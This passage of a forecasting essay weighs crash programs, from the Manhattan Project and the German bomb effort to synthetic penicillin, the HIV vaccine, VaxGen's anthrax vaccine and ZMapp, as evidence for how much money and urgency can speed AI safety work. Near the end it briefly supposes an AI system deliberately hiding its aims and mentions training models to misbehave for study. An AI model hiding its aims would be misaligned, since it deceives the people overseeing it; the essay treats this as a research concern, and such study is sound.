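| Site or item | Cost (dollars of the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
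| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

About 80 percent of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that made the nuclear material. Los Alamos, the laboratory at the center of most books and films about the project, received 4 percent. Adding the other research budget and the Oak Ridge laboratories brings research to only about 9 percent. Wellerstein concludes that the project was arguably more an industrial effort than a scientific one. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

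Cost is a poor measure of difficulty. An expensive factory can depend on a cheap discovery, and the uranium and plutonium would have been useless without a working design. But the breakdown does suggest that a sudden increase in money let the government try several known approaches at once. This was possible because physicists in several countries already understood chain reactions and the basic ideas behind enrichment. Oak Ridge had three enrichment plants that used different processes, Hanford made plutonium as an alternative to uranium, and the heavy water plants were a backup in case graphite didn't work in Hanford's reactors.

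If Christiano's odds are right, alignment researchers, by contrast, have no proven method that only needs to be scaled up. The Manhattan Project is therefore better evidence about the parts of AI safety work that people already know how to do, such as patching security holes or producing protective equipment, than about whether money and talent can produce a missing idea on schedule.

The wartime government also shaped what the public knows about the project. It could safely declassify much of the physics, which scientists elsewhere already knew, but it kept the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering secret. The official account published in 1945, the Smyth Report, was therefore mostly about physics. Wellerstein adds that stories about brilliant scientists are more fun than stories about constructing large buildings. Someone who learns about the project from popular accounts will know a lot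 about its research but very little about the work that took most of the money.

### Was it a fluke?

Some critics think we can learn little about other programs from the Manhattan Project. In *Was the Manhattan Project a Fluke?*, McGowan (2019) argues that it was an exception and that many "New Manhattan Projects" have failed since. John McGowan, a software developer with a doctorate in physics, published the argument on his own website, without peer review. He starts from the claim that inventors usually need much trial and error, often including many failed tests of the complete machine. But the first atomic device worked in its first test, in July 1945, and both bombs used against Japan worked the following month.

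McGowan also thinks that attempts at a breakthrough nearly always fail until somebody makes an enabling discovery, and that people can usually identify that discovery only in hindsight. If he is right, governments can't ensure success by funding many programs at once. Ten independent programs that each have a 20 percent chance of success would produce at least one success about 89 percent of the time, but if all ten lack the same discovery, they will all fail.

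This is a useful warning, but McGowan supports it with hand-picked failures and doesn't count how many large programs governments launched or how many failed. "Fluke" could also mean either unusual or lucky. The project was certainly unusual in its size and in how well its first test went. A single success can't show whether it was also lucky, but the parallel production methods count against pure luck, since the project could have survived the failure of some of them.

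The economists Daniel Gross and Sampat point out instead that the Manhattan Project, which they don't consider a fluke, grew out of a much larger effort. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that Bush headed, supported work on dozens of technologies, including radar, rockets, antibiotics and vaccines. Its staff chose problems together with the military, which would use the results, and funded competing approaches where the uncertainty was greatest. They also helped move inventions into production and sent scientists to the front to teach soldiers to use them.

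Gross and Sampat think this agency is a better model than the Manhattan Project for a crisis that raises many problems at once. They note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government had Operation Warp Speed for vaccines but nothing like it for tests, treatments or safety in schools. In crunch time, when Cotra would want several kinds of protective work to proceed together, a program built around one famous goal could likewise succeed while the other work went undone.

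Taking only the bomb from the agency's portfolio selects its most spectacular result. Gross and Sampat look at the portfolio more broadly, which helps, but the technologies they name are also successes. They acknowledge that the agency's methods would be harder to apply today to problems such as climate change, where users are scattered, politics is divided and private firms must implement the solutions. Much of this also applies to AI.

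### The case for using it anyway

The best reason to keep the Manhattan Project in the reference class is that few other programs combined such high stakes with such urgency. Its founders feared that an enemy would get a catastrophic weapon first, and they believed that a delay of months could matter. By contrast, Apollo's planners competed mainly for prestige, and a slow energy program meant higher prices. Even Wellerstein accepts that another Manhattan Project could make sense against a threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb, and people who think advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity believe they face such a threat.

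That similarity matters more for some forecasts than others. The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a frightened government can find money quickly, override normal procedures and persuade talented people to leave other work. But fear doesn't make a technical problem easier. If researchers don't know how to align a superintelligent system, high stakes give them a reason to try harder but no reason to expect an answer within nine months.

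*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. The usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies have civilian and military uses and could cause global harm. But the works also note large differences. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and governments find it harder to monitor than uranium. There is also no shared understanding of AI's dangers comparable to the one that formed about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

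Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, argues that the analogy is still useful because most of its applications don't require the two cases to be alike. Analysts can draw on nuclear history for a vocabulary to discuss rivalry and deterrence, for warnings about approaches that failed, and for evidence that governments once took similarly ambitious proposals seriously, which makes new ones easier to discuss. This defense is reasonable, but none of these uses involves estimating how likely a crash program is to succeed. Hatz included only works that drew on the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI. Scholars who found the comparison useless had less reason to write such works, so the sample probably leans toward people who think it helps.

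One of the warnings, from the philosopher Toby Ord, bears directly on crunch time. In a 2022 study that Hatz discusses, Ord looked at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extraordinary security. He concluded that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems. Even with security as strict as that of Los Alamos, he expects key ideas to leak and rivals to stay close behind, leaving little time for research on safety and control. If he is right, a leading company might have less lead time than it thinks.

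Several works in the review also caution against relying too heavily on history. Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can find out what would have happened with half the money or a different director. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts to put atomic energy under international control, warn that they have only one case and that the historical record may be biased. The closest comparison is what other governments did at the time with much the same knowledge of physics.

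## The German nuclear program: failed, abandoned or never a crash program

Germany began the Second World War with at least as good a start in nuclear research as the United States. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in Berlin in December 1938. By the end of September 1939 the German army had taken over the country's uranium research and drawn up a plan of work, while the US government had so far contributed $1,500. Germany ended the war without a bomb or even a working reactor. Its program counts as a failure comparable to the Manhattan Project only if Germany tried to build a bomb, and historians disagree about whether it did. The answer can move a forecaster's estimate of the success rate of crash programs from 25 percent to 100 percent.

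### From the army's takeover to an unfinished reactor

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. A country that wanted a bomb could separate uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238, which is slow and expensive because the two are chemically identical. It could also build a reactor, then called a pile, in which some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium. Plutonium also works in a bomb, and chemists can extract it from the used fuel. A pile of natural uranium needs a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them.

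Two German groups started separately in April 1939. Abraham Esau, head of physics at the civilian Reich Research Council, organized a conference in Berlin, and the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the War Office about the possibility of very powerful explosives. Within days of the outbreak of war, the army ordered Esau to stop and took the uranium oxide he had collected (Reed 2020, *Piles of piles*). Army Ordnance, its weapons office, put the physicist Kurt Diebner in charge and brought in Werner Heisenberg to work out the theory of chain reactions.

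The takeover did not unite the research groups in one project. Diebner built piles at Gottow, near Berlin, and Heisenberg and his collaborators built theirs in Leipzig and Berlin. The groups argued over materials and worked separately until very near the end of the war.

Many accounts blame the program's troubles on its choice of moderator. In Reed's 2020 version, Walther Bothe wrongly concluded in January 1941 that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, which left Germany dependent on heavy water, a material that was hard to get. Reed has evidently changed his mind, because Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) reject that story in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*. They date the choice of heavy water to May 1940 and, citing newer research, say that Bothe correctly measured German graphite, which contained more impurities than American graphite. Heavy water also allowed a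 more compact reactor, and Germany had just occupied Norway, which had the world's only large heavy water plant. But the plant initially made only 10 kilograms a month, and Allied and Norwegian saboteurs later attacked it. If one bad measurement had ruined the program, a second attempt might easily have gone better, whereas a shortage of suitable materials would have hampered any attempt.

By December 1941 the German advance had stalled outside Moscow and the economy was under strain. Erich Schumann, an army research official, told the institutes that he could justify uranium work only if it was certain to have a practical use soon. On December 16 the army decided to cut its funding sharply and return the project to the Reich Research Council. Army Ordnance compiled a report from 140 secret papers for a further review in February 1942. Its writers praised plutonium as a future explosive in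 the introduction and conclusion, but Popp and colleagues found that the technical chapters described no work on it.

Heisenberg wanted the research to continue. According to the historian Mark Walker, he told political leaders that the new explosives would have an "utterly unimaginable effect" and that Germany had to carry on because the Americans were probably working on them too. He did not promise a weapon in time for the war. In early June 1942 he met Albert Speer, the minister of munitions, and told him that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no method of enriching uranium on a large scale. Speer later recalled being told to expect nothing for three or four years. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker in Berlin for a large pile, and the project continued as reactor research.

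American scientists had made a similar forecast. In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that an all-out effort might produce bombs in three or four years, and President Roosevelt approved its recommendations. The bombing of Hiroshima came three years and nine months after the committee's report. Germany decided against an all-out effort, largely because it needed results sooner and had fewer resources to spare.

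The German and American reactor programs were still close in mid-1942. In about May 1942 a pile in Leipzig gave off more neutrons than its neutron source put in, and Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago got a similar result a month or two later. Then a chemical explosion destroyed the Leipzig pile. In December Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, using some 350,000 kilograms of graphite and more than 40,000 kilograms of uranium and uranium oxide.

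The German physicists never reached that stage. From 1943, air raids drove their institutes out of Berlin. At the end of January 1945 they moved their largest experiment to a wine cellar cut into a cliff at Haigerloch, in southern Germany. They rebuilt the pile there, but it did not sustain a chain reaction, and American troops captured it on April 23.

### Money, staff and materials

Reed and Popp and colleagues supply most of the figures below.

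| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 10 million marks ($4 million) | About $2 billion |
| People at the peak | About 70 scientists | About 125,000, many in construction |
| Piles built by the end of 1946 | About 20 | About 60 |
| Uranium metal | 13,700 kg made during the whole war | 100,000 kg in one reactor at Oak Ridge |
| Heavy water | 1,400 kg in the last large pile | About 30,000 kg made by the end of 1945, a third of it in Canada |
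| Cyclotrons running in 1939 | None | 9 |

The staff figures exaggerate the gap because the American total includes all staff, while the German one includes only scientists. A fairer comparison might be with the Los Alamos laboratory, which employed about 2,500 scientists, engineers and other specialists at its peak. The cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, matter because they were the only way to make enough plutonium to study before anyone had a working reactor.

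At the exchange rate of the time, the United States spent 500 times as much as Germany. Relative to the size of each economy, the ratio was closer to 200, because Popp and colleagues calculate that 2 billion marks burdened Germany about as much as 2 billion dollars burdened the United States.

Germany spent 2 billion marks on a single weapon, the V-2 rocket. Popp and colleagues say Speer started the V-2 program only once he was convinced that an atomic bomb was futile. The program used some 60,000 forced laborers and concentration camp prisoners, about a third of whom died, and produced more than 600 rockets a month. The rockets flew but were too inaccurate to hit their targets reliably. A list of German crash programs should therefore start with the V-2. The German government was able to run such a program but did not run one for uranium.

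### Why no bomb came

The most revealing evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists after the war and secretly recorded their conversations. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. He argued that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, though roughly 70 kilograms was enough. He admitted that he had never worked out the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A week later he gave his colleagues a lecture that corrected many of his mistakes.

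The transcripts became public in 1992. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who published an annotated edition, concluded that the Germans knew a few general principles but had not seriously investigated any of the details. In his view, they had decided that a bomb was too big and too costly for wartime Germany, and "Morality had nothing to do with it." Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, agreed that Heisenberg "did not work on a bomb". According to the biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, Bethe reasoned that Heisenberg did not know critical information he could have derived if he had tried.

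In a 1998 book, Paul Lawrence Rose argued that Heisenberg never overcame certain misconceptions about fission, and that German leaders therefore never pressed for a bomb. The one-ton estimate fits this account well. Heisenberg's quick correction of that estimate counts against the account, but not decisively, because by then he knew that someone had built a working bomb.

In *Heisenberg's War* (1993), the journalist Thomas Powers argued that Heisenberg deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler. This account originated with Heisenberg and his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who claimed after the war that they had visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1941 to seek his help in persuading Allied physicists not to build atomic bombs. Walker finds that this doesn't fit how they behaved on their wartime travels, and thinks Heisenberg was trying to find out how far the Americans had got.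 Most historians of the subject now reject the claim of deliberate resistance.

Some evidence does suggest reluctance, however. Popp and colleagues report that Heisenberg blocked plans to bring a captured cyclotron from Copenhagen to Germany, and that the physicist Wolfgang Gentner kept the program's scientists from using one in Paris. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, offers a more modest defense than Powers. He argues that Heisenberg sincerely judged a bomb unfeasible during the war and felt relieved that he did not have to choose between building one and risking his life by refusing.

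Walker puts more weight on the decisions of the army and government. In his PBS essay *Nazis and the Bomb*, he writes that Germany had no bomb because its leaders "did not really try". He also calls it reasonable for Army Ordnance to have kept the work at laboratory scale. But he thinks the scientists did as much as they could with the resources they had. In his 2024 book, he concludes that whether the scientists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means.

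Popp and colleagues object strongly to this account of the scientists. In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls outlined how a uranium bomb would work in only a few days in early 1940. They underestimated the critical mass, but their memorandum gave the British government something to act on, and nobody in Germany produced an equivalent. Scientists in Germany published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and Heisenberg published a book on cosmic rays. Peierls followed the German journals during the first years of the war and inferred that "Germany had no crash program". He was right, though he couldn't be sure at the time because the publications might have been a deception.

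### Failure, abandonment and non-start

A failed program is one that had backing and missed its goal. An abandoned program is one that its sponsors stopped before the outcome was settled. A non-start is a program that somebody proposed or planned but nobody put into effect. The historians' accounts lead to different entries in a forecaster's data:

- **Failure.** If German scientists pursued a bomb as hard as they could and lost to bad physics, rivalry or air raids, the case lowers the success rate.
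- **Abandonment.** If the army considered a bomb and sensibly decided against it, the case shows that well-informed people thought the goal was out of reach in the time they had.
- **Non-start.** If nobody launched a bomb program, the case cannot lower the success rate of crash programs. It belongs in a different calculation, of how often governments that could start such a program do so.

Historians do not always use these labels consistently. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, Reed (2025) asks why the program "failed so spectacularly" and lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes. In the 2026 article, he and his co-authors say that the bomb program was never started and so did not fail. Both descriptions can rest on the same facts, because a project with low priority and limited resources is not a crash program.

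The evidence on money and staff favors calling the bomb program a non-start. Wellerstein also describes the German work as exploratory and says it never received the resources of a true bomb production program. The decision in the winter of 1941–42 was not to expand the work. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* similarly says that by the end of 1942 the Germans had judged a bomb project unlikely to succeed, and that they continued their research without ever organizing it on an industrial scale. The same project's reactor work, though not a crash program, was a failed attempt, because German physicists had a definite goal, worked toward it for more than five years and did not reach it.

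If a forecaster classes the German bomb program as abandoned, it becomes what statisticians call a censored case, one where observation stopped before the outcome was known. Leaving out censored cases does little harm if they stopped for reasons unrelated to their chance of success, such as a fire that destroyed the laboratory. But the German army withdrew because it did not expect a usable result in time, and leaving out programs that stopped for that reason will push the estimated success rate up.

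The army's pessimism also seems to have been correct. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and that a few plutonium bombs would have been barely possible if it had begun a full-scale project by about mid-1940. Even the United States tested its first bomb more than two months after Germany surrendered.

### One in four or one in one

Japan had two wartime projects. The army's, under the physicist Yoshio Nishina in Tokyo, tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion, which separates light and heavy molecules between a hot surface and a cold one. Harteck had given up on the same method in 1941. An air raid in April 1945 destroyed the building that held Nishina's equipment. The navy's project, under Bunsaku Arakatsu in Kyoto, was still designing a centrifuge when the war ended. Both were small laboratory projects with very little uranium. By 1943, a committee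 of physicists advising the navy had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle, but that even the United States probably could not build one during the war.

If all four efforts count as attempts, one in four produced a bomb by the end of 1945, a success rate of 25 percent. If only programs with full industrial backing count, the American one is the only case and the success rate is 100 percent. The two figures are linked:

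share that produced a bomb = share that got full backing × success rate of fully backed programs

1/4 = 1/4 × 1/1

The 25 percent comes entirely from the first factor. It reflects three sponsors' decisions not to build factories and doesn't measure how well the factories would have worked.

Governments decide which programs to back partly by asking which are likely to succeed, so counting only fully backed programs favors likely successes, even though it seems fairer than expecting 70 scientists to do the work of 125,000 people. In the summer of 1941 the American effort would not have counted as fully backed either. Its research contracts between the autumn of 1940 and the attack on Pearl Harbor totaled only about $300,000. The large sums came after a British committee had explained how a bomb would work and the National Academy had judged the timetable feasible. Less favorable reports might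 well have left the United States with another small laboratory project, which this rule would then exclude.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose governments are considering 20 programs. With full backing, ten would each have an 80 percent chance of success, and the other ten, which face problems nobody yet knows how to solve, would each have a 10 percent chance. Good advisers can usually tell the two kinds apart, so governments back nine of the easier programs and one of the harder ones. On average, 7.3 of those ten would succeed, or 73 percent. If governments had backed all 20, an average of nine would have succeeded, or 45 percent. A forecaster who applied the 73 percent rate to one of the harder programs would overestimate its chances by a factor of about seven. This error would remain even if every backed program were on record.

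The second rule is still right for estimating what a fully backed program can achieve. If an AI company has already committed its lead time, most of its computing power and its best researchers to safety work, and wants to know what to expect from the next nine months, the German and Japanese projects are poor guides because they never had comparable resources. The forecaster should still ask whether the new program has passed a test of feasibility, as the American project had by the end of 1941. An AI safety program might not have, because a government could reasonably back one in response to a great danger even if its advisers thought the chance of success was low.

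Forecasting whether an AI safety effort will succeed requires estimating both the chance that it is launched and the chance that it succeeds once launched. Cotra's main worry, that companies will never shift their AI labor to safety, concerns the chance of launch. The German and Japanese cases are relevant evidence on that chance because both governments saw a possible breakthrough and put their resources elsewhere.

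Neither percentage is precise. A single success is consistent with almost any odds, and including three small projects narrows the range only a little. For one success in four independent attempts, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to about 81 percent. The wartime programs were also not independent, because the Allies bombed German and Japanese laboratories and attacked Germany's supply of heavy water.

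The choice of four cases is also questionable. The Soviet Union had a small wartime project, and counting it would make the rate one in five. France could also be counted, since its physicists had built six experimental piles and filed a patent on a nuclear explosive before Germany invaded in 1940. The rate also depends on the end date. Fear of a German bomb drove the early American work, and if the deadline was Germany's surrender in May 1945, none of the programs met it.

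## Emergency drug and vaccine programs that stalled

Synthetic penicillin, the HIV vaccine, a US anthrax vaccine and the Ebola drug ZMapp are clearer examples of failure than the German bomb, which Germany may never have tried to build. Each program had sponsors, a definite goal and people working hard on it, but none delivered what its backers wanted in time. They failed for different reasons, which matter to a forecaster because extra money can remove some obstacles much more easily than others.

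### Synthetic penicillin

Penicillin appears on many lists of wartime triumphs. In 1940 and 1941, Howard Florey's group at Oxford University showed that penicillin, which a mold produces, could cure infections in mice and in a few patients. The group could not make enough for proper trials, and British drug companies could not help, so Florey went to the United States in 1941. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe how the US government's Committee on Medical Research then backed both fermentation (growing the mold in bulk and extracting the drug) and synthesis (building the molecule from simpler chemicals) at the same time.

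Trying to synthesize penicillin was a sensible bet. According to *Antibacterial Warfare* (Short, 2021), a gram of crude material from the mold cost at least $100 and averaged 5 percent penicillin, so the penicillin in it cost at least $2,000 a gram. At the end of 1942 the United States had enough penicillin to treat about 100 patients. Chemists on both sides of the Atlantic thought synthesis was feasible, and some promised results within months.

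The American effort became a formal program in late 1943. The notes to *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983) list nine drug and chemical companies, including Merck, Pfizer and Squibb, and two universities, Cornell and Michigan. The Department of Agriculture also took part. Several of the companies were already working on synthesis at their own expense, so the government gave them unfunded token contracts, mainly to get them to share results and patents.

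British chemists worked on the problem too. Hahn (1983), in *Penicillin Until 1957*, counts some 40 laboratories in the two countries. The usual figure of at least 1,000 chemists is a participant's estimate from John Sheehan, who worked on penicillin at Merck during the war. Time's *Penicillin Synthesis* put the cost at $20 million, a press estimate that is only about 1 percent of what the Manhattan Project cost. Still, 1,000 chemists is about 14 times the number of scientists in the German uranium project at its peak, so the effort was too large to dismiss as a small laboratory project that never had a chance.

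The chemists' main difficulty was that they did not know the molecule's structure, meaning which atoms were joined to which, and they needed it to plan a synthesis. Chemists usually found a structure by breaking the molecule into pieces, identifying them and working out how they had fitted together. Even determining which atoms this molecule contained was hard. Swann notes that the Oxford group at first published formulas without sulfur, although one of its own tests had suggested that it was present.

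By 1943 the chemists knew both halves of the penicillin molecule. Dorothy Hodgkin, who studied penicillin crystals with X-rays at Oxford, recalled in a 1990 interview for Web of Stories that the two leading proposals for joining the halves were drawn in her laboratory on the same day. One contained a beta-lactam, a strained four-atom ring. The other, which the Oxford chemist Robert Robinson favored, had a more ordinary ring called an oxazolone. Hodgkin said that once Robinson had this idea, he could never consider the other. A group in London proposed more complicated structures with three rings.

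*Roots* (1990), a set of reminiscences about this research, dates the beta-lactam proposal to October 1943 and says it remained controversial until 1945. Merck's chemists could not confirm it, and comparison was harder because the molds in Oxford and America made slightly different penicillins. X-ray work at Oxford confirmed the beta-lactam structure in January 1945. The companies had therefore spent about the first year of the formal program without an agreed target.

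Some early results also made the wrong structure look promising. In January 1944, Merck reported making a trace of real penicillin by combining an oxazolone with penicillamine, a known fragment of the molecule. Oxford chemists did much the same two months later. In 1946, Vincent du Vigneaud's team at Cornell purified a small amount made from these ingredients. Time reported that the team added radioactive sulfur to the synthetic product, mixed it with natural penicillin and found that the two stayed together through every chemical treatment. This was good evidence that the molecules were identical, but the work produced only a pinch of brown crystals, and du Vigneaud did not claim that synthesis could compete with production from mold.

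Fermentation had meanwhile solved the supply problem. Gross and Sampat give US output as 117.5 billion units in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. A patient needed about a million units, so production at the later rate could treat about 650,000 people a month. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1. By December 1945 there was still no practical synthesis, and the US government withdrew its support.

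Sheehan returned to the problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1948 and completed the first full synthesis of a penicillin in 1957. Corey and Roberts, in *John Clark Sheehan*, say that no other leading chemist then saw any reason to attempt it. Sheehan compared the task to "placing an anvil on top of a house of cards", because the harsh conditions chemists normally used to close a ring would destroy penicillin's. He closed it with a carbodiimide, a mild reagent he had helped introduce in the 1950s for joining amino acids. Wartime chemists had lacked both an agreed structure for penicillin and a reagent mild enough to close the ring.

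Sheehan knew the structure from the start, had a long published record of failed attempts to learn from, and could get as much natural penicillin as he needed, so it would be a mistake to conclude from his success that a small group with nine years is better than 1,000 chemists with two. Synthesis failed as a way to produce penicillin for the war, but Swann argues that the wartime program was not a complete waste, since its findings led to important drugs in the 1950s and later. Chemists made those drugs by modifying a core that the mold supplied.

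The parallel program may also have slowed the approach that worked, though such programs are often good insurance. Companies considering an expensive fermentation plant had to worry that a cheap synthesis would soon make it worthless, and Gross and Sampat report claims that this fear delayed investment.

Wartime penicillin is one success if a forecaster counts each program's goal as a case, because the Allies got their drug, but one success and one failure if each technical approach is a case. The atomic bomb is also one success by goal, but three successes and two failures by approach. Gross and Sampat list five methods of making bomb material that were under development in May 1942, two of which the government later dropped. Together, the two programs have a success rate of two out of two by goal but four out of seven, or 57 percent, by approach.

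Whether to count goals or approaches depends on the question. An estimate of whether a crash program will find any way to make AI systems safe should count goals, while an estimate of whether one particular line of research will work within the window should count approaches. Popular lists almost never mention the approaches that failed inside a successful program.

### The HIV vaccine

On April 23, 1984, the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. People often misremember this as a promise of a finished vaccine by then. The first US trial in volunteers began in 1987, only about a year later than she had hoped, but readiness for testing proved a poor indicator of how close a working vaccine was.

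In a speech at Morgan State University in May 1997, President Bill Clinton called for an AIDS vaccine within ten years. He compared the task to President Kennedy's Moon goal and announced a new vaccine research center at the National Institutes of Health. Worldwide spending on HIV vaccine research grew to nearly $1 billion a year by 2007, when the deadline expired.

The deadline passed without an HIV vaccine. Two large trials of a candidate called AIDSVAX failed in 2003. In September 2007, Merck stopped vaccinations in a trial of about 3,000 people because its candidate proved ineffective, and later analysis suggested that it had made some men more likely to become infected. In 2009, a trial of more than 16,000 people in Thailand found that a combination of two vaccines reduced infections by about 31 percent, the best result so far but too weak for general use. A modified version failed in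 South Africa in 2020, and another large trial, Mosaico, was stopped in 2023 for lack of effect. No HIV vaccine had been licensed by 2026, 42 years after Heckler's announcement.

Vaccines usually imitate a natural infection so that the immune system learns a response that already works. This greatly helped the makers of COVID-19 vaccines, since most people recover from COVID-19. Almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, so researchers had no successful immune response to copy. The virus also mutates quickly, covers its surface with sugars that antibodies have trouble getting past, and inserts its genes into human cells soon after infection. A vaccine therefore has to work almost immediately against a huge variety of strains.

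A few people develop antibodies that block many strains, though usually only after years of infection. Much recent research tries to produce these antibodies with a series of different shots, each guiding the immune system a step further. Early trials have shown that the first step can work in people, which is real progress but far from showing protection. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health told the two main university consortia doing this research that it would not renew their funding.

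The search also shows why effort alone could not meet a ten-year deadline. To learn whether a vaccine prevents infection, researchers must vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who becomes infected. The Thai trial began in 2003 and reported in 2009. The South African trial of the modified version began in 2016 and stopped in 2020. Testing one idea and one attempt to improve it took more than 16 years. More money could have paid for larger trials and for testing several ideas at once, but researchers would still have needed the results of one round before designing the next.

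This case should most worry anyone planning for crunch time. If alignment researchers need to try a method, see how it fails and try again, they can make roughly as many attempts as fit in the time available. Nine months allows about 39 attempts of a week each, but only three that take three months. AI labor could shorten each attempt, and many software experiments are already much faster than a vaccine trial. AI labor may help less if the failure that matters appears only after a system has been in use for a long time.

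As with penicillin, other approaches have met part of the need. Daily pills have prevented HIV infection in people at high risk since 2012. In 2025 the United States approved lenacapavir, an injection given every six months, for the same purpose. A forecaster who defined the goal as preventing HIV infection would record a late, partial success, but neither drug gives the lasting protection governments hoped a vaccine would provide.

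### VaxGen's anthrax vaccine

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and US senators, and five people died. The United States already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, but it was old and required a long series of shots, and the government wanted a modern one made from a single purified protein. In July 2004 Congress set up Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion fund for buying defenses against biological and other attacks.

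BioShield's first large contract went to VaxGen, the small California company behind AIDSVAX. In November 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services agreed to pay $877.5 million for 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine, enough to give 25 million people three shots each. VaxGen was to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years.

The vaccine was much less mature than this schedule implied. Its protein broke down in storage, so VaxGen could not show that stockpiled doses would keep their strength. In May 2006 the department gave the company more time. In November the Food and Drug Administration refused to let the next human trial start until VaxGen had dealt with the problem. VaxGen missed a December deadline to begin that trial, and the government canceled the contract the next day without receiving any doses.

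The failure had financial as well as technical causes. Companies often fix unstable vaccines by changing the formula and testing again, but VaxGen's contract made this hard. VaxGen would be paid only when it delivered usable vaccine, so it had to finance the repairs itself. It had received more than $90 million in earlier development contracts, but it was a small company with no other major product to pay for a long delay. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the department had awarded the contract too early, that VaxGen had taken unrealistic risks, and that important requirements had been unclear at the start.

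More money probably could have helped here if it had come earlier and on different terms. Congress reached a similar conclusion in December 2006, the month of the cancellation, when it created an agency to support products between the laboratory and the stockpile and allowed the government to pay companies as they passed milestones. VaxGen might still have failed with such payments. Its vaccine has never been licensed, although another company bought the rights in 2008 and continued the work.

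Most of the $877.5 million in VaxGen's program was promised payment for a product that did not yet exist. The total therefore overstates the resources VaxGen had and makes the program look more comparable to a large wartime project than it was. If an AI company promises a fifth of its computing power to safety research, a forecaster should likewise ask how much the researchers can use now and what happens to the rest if they miss a target.

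### ZMapp

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 infected more than 28,000 people in West Africa and killed more than 11,000. There was no proven treatment, but one of the most promising candidates was ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies that Mapp Biopharmaceutical grew in tobacco plants. In August 2014, researchers reported that it had saved all 18 infected monkeys that received it, including some first treated five days after infection.

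By September 2014, doctors had used up the world's supply of ZMapp, an experimental Ebola drug, on seven patients. Two American aid workers recovered after receiving it, which brought the drug wide publicity, but they had also had intensive hospital care. That month the US government gave its developer, Mapp Biopharmaceutical, a $24.9 million contract to make more and prepare for trials. The drug's antibodies were produced in tobacco plants, which needed weeks to grow, and purifying the antibodies took longer still.

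A randomized trial of ZMapp began in Liberia in early 2015 and later extended to Sierra Leone, Guinea and the United States. The investigators planned to enroll 200 patients and give half of them ZMapp on top of the best available care. But the epidemic had peaked in the autumn of 2014, and the trial ended in January 2016 with only 72 patients. Of the 71 whose results could be analyzed, 13 of the 35 who received that care alone died (37 percent), as did 8 of the 36 who also received ZMapp (22 percent).

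The apparent benefit was large, but with so few patients it could easily have been luck. The investigators calculated a 91.2 percent probability that ZMapp was better than standard care alone, below the 97.5 percent they had required in advance. The data were compatible with anything from 36 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 7 more. If the trial had enrolled all 200 patients and the death rates had stayed the same, a similar calculation would have given a probability of about 99 percent, but the rates might have changed.

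A later trial justified the investigators' caution. In 2018 and 2019, during an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, researchers compared ZMapp with three other drugs in 681 patients. About half of the patients who received ZMapp died, compared with about a third of those who received either of two newer antibody treatments. Both newer drugs later won US approval. Every patient received one of the four drugs, so the trial could not show whether ZMapp was better than standard care. That question is still open, but it matters less to doctors now that they have better drugs.

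ZMapp is hard to score. The program stopped because other people had brought the West African epidemic under control, not because the drug was shown to fail. It is therefore a censored case, but a forecaster who asks whether the program produced a proven treatment before the epidemic ended should record a failure.

Once the epidemic was fading, no amount of money could have produced more patients for a trial. The program was least prepared in the summer of 2014, when cases were rising fast and the chance to learn was greatest. If money had been spent earlier on a stockpile of a few hundred doses and a trial plan that the affected countries had already approved, doctors could have started enrolling patients that summer.

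AI safety researchers could face a similar shortage. The behavior that worries them most, such as an AI system deliberately hiding its aims, may be rare until systems become very capable, and by then there may be little time to study it. Unlike Ebola doctors, they can deliberately train models to misbehave and test their methods on those models. It is uncertain how well such results carry over to naturally occurring cases, just as it was uncertain how well the results from the 18 monkeys would carry over to people.

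### Which failures more money could have cured

| Program | Main reason it stalled | Effect of more money during the window | What would have helped more |
|---|---|---|---|
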